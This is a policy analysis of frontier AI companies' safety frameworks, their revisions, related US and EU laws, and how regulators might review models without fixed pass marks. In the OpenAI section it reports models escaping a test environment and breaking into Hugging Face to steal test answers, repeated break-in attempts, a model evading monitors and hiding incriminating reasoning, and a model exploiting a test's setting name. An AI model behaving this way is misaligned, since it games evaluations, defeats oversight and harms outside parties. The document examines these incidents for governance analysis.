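| Left to judgement | Whether there is a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
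| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An internal governance body |
| If rivals are less careful | No promise to meet its own industry-wide recommendations alone | May lower its safeguards under stated conditions | Acknowledges that its security measures work fully only if others adopt them |

The Google DeepMind entries on who decides and on rivals come from ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a site that tracks changes to company terms. The internal body reviews a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough to release widely. Google DeepMind (2025) said its process ends in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the new tracked levels but found the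 governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

Companies have a practical reason for measuring ability more precisely than remaining risk. They can give a model 322 virology questions in an afternoon, but nobody can run a thousand trials to see how often a released model leads to a catastrophe. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore requires an argument instead of a score, and warns that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

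### The fourth level of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous ability with required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It described the third level in 2023 and left the fourth for later, but committed to defining the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below.

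This was a reasonable way to begin without complete criteria, because the next ones would be due by the time a more capable model arrived. Anthropic dropped the commitment after 18 months, in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into levels and that defining tests for the next level would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two.

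Anthropic first applied the third level in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it added the stronger protections as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model could give this help, but as in the Heron example, uncertainty counted against the model.

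In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the third level. The standard had never required protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the month it first had to meet the standard.

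By early 2026 the company was having trouble judging whether its models had crossed another threshold, the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This time it did not treat the model as having crossed the threshold, but it did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, similar to the one the policy required for models that had crossed it.

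Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3. The company still uses the old levels to describe its existing safeguards, but it no longer lists safeguards for future levels because it found such lists "overly rigid". It never published a full list of safeguards for the fourth level.

Version 3 lists Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry alongside the company's own plans. For a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends that every developer be able to show that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those of the third level to a wider range of uses. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

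It is hard for a company to fail a standard based on arguments when it also judges those arguments. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The report gives outsiders more reasoning to check than the US government has offered for its decisions, but outsiders who found the reasoning weak could not stop a release.

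### What OpenAI did at Critical

OpenAI also left its highest level, Critical, unfinished. Its 2025 framework listed safeguards for High models, but for Critical ones it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The halt was a sensible default because it gave the company a strong reason to write the missing standard.

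A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical a few weeks earlier, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that several specialists thought the models now met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that, on a plain reading, they did. But he pointed out that the phrase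 "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the attack may not have used the most serious kinds of flaw. OpenAI did not answer Fortune magazine's question about the rating and said it was reviewing the incident.

Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, was the first model to receive the rating. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. The company told Axios that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first such commitment by a leading developer over cyber risk.

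OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, while smaller-scale training and testing continued under stricter controls. Monitoring alone took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covered.

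On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the definition of Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The model went on sale two days later. OpenAI therefore formally rated Astra Critical only when it was ready to approve the release, so it never officially had a Critical model without suitable safeguards.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal rating, OpenAI had already specified the safeguards and had nothing left to halt. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical, the company halted only part of the work and continued some training and testing of Astra. OpenAI could reply that it had specified suitable controls for that work before allowing it. But it had not yet updated the framework. On 18 August it was still planning the revision, and the announcement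 of 1 September used the 2025 definition and mentioned no new version.

OpenAI's rating was a fairly strict reading of mixed evidence. In one test, Astra spent 29 hours finding unknown flaws in a web browser and turning them into a working attack, then 12 more adapting the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside testing firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that last result to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one and accepted the extra delay. This counts against the idea that companies always interpret thresholds in their own favour.

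The decision that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The announcement gave no refusal rate that Astra had to reach, so readers can't tell whether 85 percent would also have been enough. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But the system card also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to, and that it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

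OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same Critical rating. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. The institute thought this result supported the rating. The 2025 framework has no level above Critical, so unless the revision adds one, OpenAI could release models with much greater cyber abilities than these two without crossing another threshold.

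### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

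Suppose Larch's filter stops 95 percent of intrusion requests, and Alder then releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 60 percent. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Larch could weaken its filter to 65 percent if attackers would use Alder's model instead. Alder could not use such a clause to go lower still, because it would have to remain more protective than Larch. The clause therefore prevents companies that follow it from undercutting each other in turn, as can happen with successive medical devices. But the least careful developer with a comparable model still determines how much everyone else may weaken their safeguards.

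OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, but rivals' releases can also influence its decisions less visibly. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group must take account of the risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. Because this is part of the ordinary assessment, the duty to announce a change does not clearly apply.

Anthropic's position changed more in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3 dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

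In two situations, Anthropic now promises to delay a model that has crossed its capability threshold for automated research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, when commercial pressure would be strongest, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

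The policy does make arguments from marginal risk harder to use. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve it. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and acknowledge any significant risk in absolute terms. If it follows these rules, readers could compare the absolute risk it accepts from one report to the next, which was impossible for most medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices.

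### Do companies revise thresholds to learn or to escape them?

The companies have good evidence that some of their early criteria were poor. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a full round of tests every three months, which led its staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also called for a safety buffer between a model's measured abilities and the next threshold, but the company could not measure that buffer with confidence. In 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the risk required.

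OpenAI's experience with Astra supports the same point. The company used to test whether models could identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that only one would. It found that some versions of the model had inferred this from the name of a software setting, which included "single_true". A release rule based on that test would have measured the wrong thing until someone changed it.

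Some revisions can be explained less generously. In 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, from an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards to a checkpoint for further tests. The company later dropped its commitment to define the next safety level before finishing the fourth, and gave up its unconditional commitment to pause two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed a research threshold. In July 2026 it decided that the automated research threshold would not count as crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasoned that other causes might keep holding progress back, so there would be no runaway acceleration. It acknowledged that the threshold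 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI has removed criteria too. Its 2025 framework dropped persuasion, previously one of its main risk categories, because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. The company said it would handle persuasion through other policies. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* found this argument unconvincing and quoted OpenAI's earlier framework, which described a Critical model as one that could persuade almost anyone to act on beliefs contrary to their own interests.

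The timing of these changes cannot show which explanation is right. A company that wants to escape a threshold will revise it as its models approach it, but so will an honest company, because that is when it learns whether the threshold makes sense. The direction of the changes is more informative, and it varies. Anthropic added new thresholds in 2025, OpenAI added protections against models acting against its wishes inside the company, and Google DeepMind added lower levels to track. Companies have been more willing to add thresholds than to keep firm promises about what they will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic has clearly weakened those promises, though it removed its unconditional commitment to pause before that commitment had forced it to stop anything.

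These revisions are not drift, because the companies published them with dates and usually with reasons. The companies could still drift in how they apply phrases such as "strong argument" and "sufficiently minimize", whose meaning can change without any edit to the document. OpenAI's new biology tests show how much discretion is involved. The Astra system card introduced three tests for Critical abilities and also reported Astra's results on them. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote each time that doing so was "difficult". On a test of predicting which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells, the threshold was 0.75 and Astra's best score was 0.45, so a somewhat lower threshold would not have changed the result. The next model may come closer, and an independent body could help by fixing the threshold before anyone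 sees that model's score.

The companies' procedure for changing their thresholds is also much weaker than a regulator's. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The public sees the new version by the day it takes effect. When the FDA defined an adequate drug study in 1970, manufacturers and their critics could comment on the proposal and challenge the final rule in court.

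### How laws borrow the companies' criteria

Governments have begun to give these frameworks legal force. GovAI notes that they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. None of these laws replaces a company's thresholds with a single pass mark for every model.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must decide how much risk is acceptable and justify its criteria. It normally does this by defining measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Anthropic had dropped a similar commitment, to define the next level in advance, four months earlier.

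The code also limits which risks a company may leave out. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law. It has a section on deciding whether to accept a risk, and defines levels for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year before. OpenAI covered the subject again because of the code, but it still chose the levels itself.

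California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the company may rewrite it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification whenever the change is material.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model that writes software, shows what happens when such a rule is unclear. In February a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and the company's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The model was OpenAI's first to reach High in cybersecurity. The framework's safeguards for models at that level include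 protections against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, when the company uses the models widely inside its own business.

OpenAI argued that those protections applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The framework mentions the ability, with the words "in conjunction with", in its description of the risk but not in its list of safeguards, so both readings have some support in the text. Although the framework is voluntary, the law means that a court might have to decide between them. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity for future models by editing the framework.

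New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and relies on the companies' frameworks, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls this a first for a state law. If auditors judge a company against its own framework, they can discover that Larch skipped a promised test or released Heron without a promised filter, but they cannot fault the framework for being too lenient.

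Anthropic already plans a yearly outside review, but its policy limits the review to whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". The September accord similarly has auditors check whether controls operate as intended. An Illinois auditor could do more only if it had the authority to assess whether the thresholds and safeguards are adequate, and a standard for judging them that the company did not write.

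## Is it safer to start without criteria or to wait?

Illinois's auditors will need an outside standard for judging companies' thresholds, and no government has published one. Legislators could delay mandatory reviews until somebody writes one, or they could let reviewers examine models now and settle the pass-fail criteria along the way.

### Reasons to start

Agreeing on a measure can take much longer than building a model. The FDA took seven years after the 1962 law to define an adequate drug study. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI systems, and the first one appeared in October 2026. AI developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a government that waited three years for a standard might let dozens of models through unexamined. If one of those models gave attackers a dangerous new ability, they could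 use it to harm people before the standard was finished.

Reviewers also learn from testing real models. Until the office in the Heron example has tested several models on its simulated network, it cannot tell whether a 5 percent limit on takeovers is strict or lenient. If the network's designers overlooked an easy way in, even a mediocre model will take over the network every time, and the limit will keep every model off the market.

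A number chosen early may be wrong and still stay in force for years, as the 40-bit limit on encryption did. Some AI laws and bills decide which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations in earlier US policy and 10²⁵ in the EU AI Act. Developers know how much computation they will use before they start training, and regulators can measure it. But a developer can plan a training run to stay just under the threshold, and more efficient methods produce the same abilities with less computation. Extra training that takes little computation can also change what a finished model can do. These thresholds only determine which models the rules cover, but a hastily chosen pass mark could have the same weaknesses.

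Some benefits of review do not depend on a pass mark. A tester who finds a jailbreak can report it, and the developer can block it before release, even if nobody has decided how many jailbreaks are too many.

### Choosing the test after seeing the results

The main danger of starting without pass-fail criteria is that reviewers may choose them after they know how the model did. Suppose the review office gives five tests to Heron, an unsafe model that has a 10 percent chance of passing each one by luck, independently of the others. The office has not said which test matters, so a pass on any of them can justify release. The chance that Heron fails all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so there is about a 41 percent chance that the office could justify releasing it.

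Even an honest reviewer who sees one pass and four failures may conclude that the test Heron passed was the most realistic.

A rule set in advance requiring a model to pass all five tests would let an unsafe model through once in 100,000 reviews, but it would also stop many safe ones. The table assumes that a safe model has a 90 percent chance of passing each test.

| Rule | Chance that an unsafe model gets through | Chance that a safe model gets through |
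|---|---|---|
| Any one pass is enough | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| One test, named beforehand | 10% | 90% |
| At least three passes out of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five passes | 0.001% | 59% |

The three-pass rule does well on both counts, but only if the office commits to it before testing. Otherwise, an office under pressure to refuse Heron could also abuse its freedom to choose the rule. Even if Heron were safe, it would fail at least one test 41 percent of the time, and the office could treat that failure as decisive.

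Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, because a weakness in the reviewers' methods can affect several of them. If the five tests always gave the same result, an unsafe model would pass 10 percent of the time under every rule in the table. Choosing the rule afterwards would then do no harm, and requiring five passes would add no protection.

The office can avoid the problem without a permanent threshold. It could write down the rule for Heron the day before testing begins and write a different one for the next model. That would let it learn from each review, though companies would still have little notice of what they had to achieve.

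### When "reviewed" sounds like "safe"

Suppose 10 of every 100 models that developers submit are unsafe. If any one pass is enough, about 4 of those 10 get through, along with nearly all of the 90 safe models. About 1 in 23 cleared models is unsafe, compared with 1 in 10 before the review. Under the three-pass rule, it would be about 1 in 1,000. Even the loose review removes more than half of the unsafe models, which is a good reason to have it.

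The benefit could disappear if customers relied too heavily on the review. If hospitals and banks could catch 7 of the 10 unsafe models with their own checks, 3 would get through. If they dropped those checks because the government had reviewed the models, 4 would get through.

De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, suggests that the government could attract volunteers by letting companies say that their models had "successfully completed" its 30-day security review. Without an acceptance threshold, a company could truthfully say this about a model that had done badly. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that vetting has value for the public only if reviewers have judged a cleared model safe on the evidence. A more modest label would help, such as "the government tested this model for 30 days and did not decide whether it was safe", but few companies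 would want to advertise that.

### Decisions made just before a deadline

When a review has no pass mark, its time limit may be the only firm number in it. Research on the FDA suggests that time limits can affect how carefully officials decide, though the evidence is disputed.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. It now aims to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

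In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and two colleagues reported that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a drug as having severe problems if the FDA added a black-box warning, its most prominent kind, or if the drug left the market. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that one FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline.

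The FDA also found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few corrections could noticeably change the comparison. Throckmorton's "vast majority" is also hard to reconcile with 88 drugs out of 314, which suggests that the two sides classified approvals differently.

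Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first examining the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After the six-month deadline for priority drugs took effect, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadline.

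Carpenter and colleagues examined 337 drugs after approval, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, whether it had priority status, and how many drugs its maker had already brought through review. Compared with the rest, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Records from advisory committees suggested that officials were cutting short the final stage of review, when they settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks. But the researchers acknowledged that deadlines could still do more good than harm by bringing drugs to patients sooner.

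In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli argued that the 2012 study contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The FDA's criticisms of the 2008 data had been partly right, though the agency had a reputation to defend.

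*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoided the dispute over the FDA's official deadlines by studying informal ones. Approvals in several countries clustered at the end of the month and year and before major holidays, and drugs approved at those times had more reported harms. This supports the idea that officials who hurry to finish make worse decisions, although companies might also submit different kinds of drugs at different times of year.

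The Cato Institute (2021) published a summary of that research with two remedies. One is to spread approvals more evenly over time. The other is a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in busy periods get a second review before final approval. An AI office could use a holding tank for models cleared in the last few days of a 30-day review. After release, it could also continue testing hosted models, which run on their developers' computers.

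FDA reviewers had months and a legal standard to apply. Someone reviewing an AI model in 30 days with no pass-fail threshold may find it harder to resist the pressure to finish, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether that pressure had changed the decision.

### Nuclear power: licences first, numbers later

The United States licensed nuclear reactors for decades without saying how much risk was acceptable. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress left the Atomic Energy Commission to define the term. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that officials did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?" They also did not calculate the risk they were accepting, and had no method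 for doing so until October 1975.

They relied on engineering instead. Applicants had to consider the accidents that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, and design and run the reactor to make them very unlikely. They also had to protect the public in case one happened, by putting the reactor inside a containment structure and away from towns. Officials used pessimistic assumptions to estimate the worst consequences of some hypothetical accidents.

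Several experts proposed numbers in the meantime. In 1973 the commission's staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. But work on an official goal began only after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when part of a reactor core in Pennsylvania melted. That May the NRC's independent advisory committee recommended numerical goals, and a presidential commission later urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy.

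The advisory committee published trial goals in 1980 as a basis for discussion. For each kind of risk, it proposed an upper limit that no reactor could exceed and a lower level to aim for. Its goal for large-scale melting of fuel was less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. That would allow a country with 100 reactors about one such accident per century, which is too rare for regulators to check the goal by counting accidents, so they had to estimate the risk from the ways pumps, valves and operators could fail.

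The NRC adopted goals for evaluation in 1983 and a final policy in 1986. Under that policy, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident or to their risk of dying of cancer. These were goals for the NRC's own policy, and "adequate protection" remained the legal test for a licence.

The reactor history is good evidence that a review can begin before anyone can put a number on the acceptable risk. It is weaker evidence for starting with no criteria at all, because the officials had detailed engineering requirements and could refuse a licence. The prolonged lack of a number was also a problem, because neither the public nor Congress could tell how much risk officials had accepted on their behalf.

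AI reviewers have no established method for calculating the chance of a catastrophe, but they could adopt protective measures that do not depend on one. A containment building is useful even if nobody knows how often a reactor will need it. Similarly, an office could require Larch to keep Heron on its own computers and sell it only to vetted customers at first. Sexton's proposal includes this kind of staged access, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure.

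### The European Union waits for its standards

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. "High-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to face requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight from 2 August 2026. Companies that follow official technical standards are legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. Without the standards, companies still have to comply, but they have to work out for themselves what would be enough.

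The standards bodies missed their first deadline, April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support tools, but legislators chose fixed dates instead.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
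|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU signed the change on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and that it took effect on 27 July, only six days before the first set of duties would have applied. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says companies faced an extra burden mainly because the standards were late, as were the national bodies that were supposed to supervise the law and check products.

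Companies now have more time to find out what the law requires, but people who apply for jobs or loans will wait another 16 months for some of the protection they were due. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply. The new dates are fixed, so the duties could begin before all the standards are ready. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

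In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" by delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Raposo thinks these requirements are too demanding, and a later start does not change them. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to fix the criteria.

The EU did not wait for standards before regulating general-purpose models, the category that includes the most powerful ones. Duties for their developers began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement a year later. The Commission has not requested standards for these models. It refers developers to the Code of Practice, under which companies define and justify their own levels of acceptable risk. Under the same law, the EU therefore postponed detailed duties that lacked standards but started broader ones that also lacked them.

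There is a reasonable case for waiting on high-risk systems while starting on the most powerful models. Thousands of companies make or use high-risk systems, and many would have paid separately for advice on the same unclear requirements. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, so regulators can discuss a vague duty with each of them. A failure in one of those models could also do far more damage than one faulty recruitment program.

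### Three American proposals

Most critics of the US framework do not want the government to stop reviewing models. De Mooy calls such reviews reasonable in principle but wants public procedures. Sexton wants the reviews to be mandatory. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but calls for Congress to set limits on that power.

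De Mooy published her five questions on 5 August 2026, just after the White House finished its framework:

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
- What will the public be told, and when?

The White House could answer all five questions without saying what result counts as a pass. De Mooy partly addresses this by asking for written reasons "tied to published standards" for each decision, but she does not propose the standards.

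Sexton comes closer to supplying the missing threshold. He would require an independent evaluation of whether a model is safe to release, and would bar the sale of any model that failed. He criticises two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, because neither requires anyone to make that judgement before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors would report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. But Sexton does not define "safe" either. If Congress made the review mandatory without a definition, officials would have the same discretion as now and more power to enforce their decisions.

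He is also undecided about who should conduct the reviews. The Commerce Department's testing centre could use classified information more easily, but government agencies can be slow and the White House could interfere. Private auditors would be further from political pressure, but the companies they examine would pay them.

### How the remedies would work

A provisional threshold would give reviewers a number to use now and require them to reconsider it later. When little is known, the office could use a pair of numbers, as the nuclear committee did. It could refuse any model that takes over the network in more than 10 percent of attempts and clear any model that it has shown does so in less than 2 percent. It would decide the cases in between individually and explain each decision. The rule would expire after a year unless the office renewed it and gave reasons.

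If the rule expires before anyone has written a new one, the office is back to deciding without criteria. If officials renew it automatically, it becomes permanent, as the "temporary bridge" in device review did. De Mooy suggests returning the question to the legislature if the reviewing authority persistently fails to report. That would put pressure on officials, but Congress may be slower than they are.

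If the office published the threshold but kept the tests secret, Larch would know what it had to achieve without seeing the questions. De Mooy compares this with export controls, which specify the encryption strength or processor performance at which a product needs a licence. The comparison works better for deciding which products to review than for deciding which pass, because anyone can count the bits in a key, but only the office would know how hard its simulated network was to break into. If it quietly built an easier network, more models would fail the same 5 percent limit. Someone with access to the tests, such as an inspector general, would have to check that they stayed comparable.

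Written reasons let competitors learn from a decision and let later readers check whether the office's standards have drifted. They do not prevent the office from choosing the decisive test after testing, because a skilled official can write a good explanation for almost any choice. To prevent that, the office would also have to record its rule before testing and give a dated copy to someone outside. It could then state in its final explanation where it had departed from the rule and why.

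De Mooy would allow five outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal authority

Such a list would stop officials from holding up a model indefinitely without calling it a decision. But an office could get around it by ordering one 30-day delay after another. A limit of one delay per model would prevent that, though reviewers might then refuse a model they could have cleared with a little more time.

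If developers can appeal, officials have a reason to prepare their decisions for review by someone else. De Mooy would let developers appeal to another government authority and would give them a written explanation of the evidence, with only narrow national security details removed. The Center for American Progress wants developers to be able to go to court and Congress to be able to override a decision, whichever legal power the government used. That would cover export controls, which led to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models and which Congress has largely exempted from ordinary judicial review.

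An appeal may come too late for a product that will be replaced within months. Appeals also tend to favor leniency, because Larch would challenge a refusal but nobody with a right to appeal would challenge an approval that was too lenient. Over many cases, successful appeals could lower the threshold for approval. Giving a public advocate the same right would correct this, if the advocate could see the test results. An override by Congress would not depend on a developer's complaint, but it would need enough votes, and members might vote according to their views of the president.

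### What should happen when time runs out?

The proposals differ most on what to do with a model that reviewers have neither cleared nor refused. De Mooy wants it released once the maximum period ends, unless the government invokes a defined legal power to continue the restriction and states its basis. The Center for American Progress would also require the executive to act and justify itself before restricting a model. Sexton would require a finding that the model is safe before release, which implies that an undecided model stays off the market. But he also wants time limits on decisions to block a model, and does not say what should happen if reviewers still have no answer when the limit expires.

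US drug law has used both defaults, release under the 1938 act and restriction since 1962.

Release by default, which lets a developer release a model unless the government objects by a set date, protects companies from officials who never decide. Without a deadline, officials may keep asking for one more study, as at the FDA, because they expect more blame for a bad approval than for a delay. The rule also makes the government find and state its objection, and it lets developers plan around a known date.

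But it gives the developer a reason to delay. Larch could submit Heron with poor documentation, take a week to answer each question, and wait for day 30. The office could stop the clock whenever Larch owed it an answer, but then the office could also extend the review by asking unnecessary questions. Without an acceptance threshold, the default could decide a large share of cases.

Restricting a model by default during review removes the developer's incentive to stall, but reviewers may still be under pressure to hurry. When the FDA missed a review deadline, the drug stayed off the market, yet approvals still piled up before the deadlines. The agency risked losing fee income if it was late too often.

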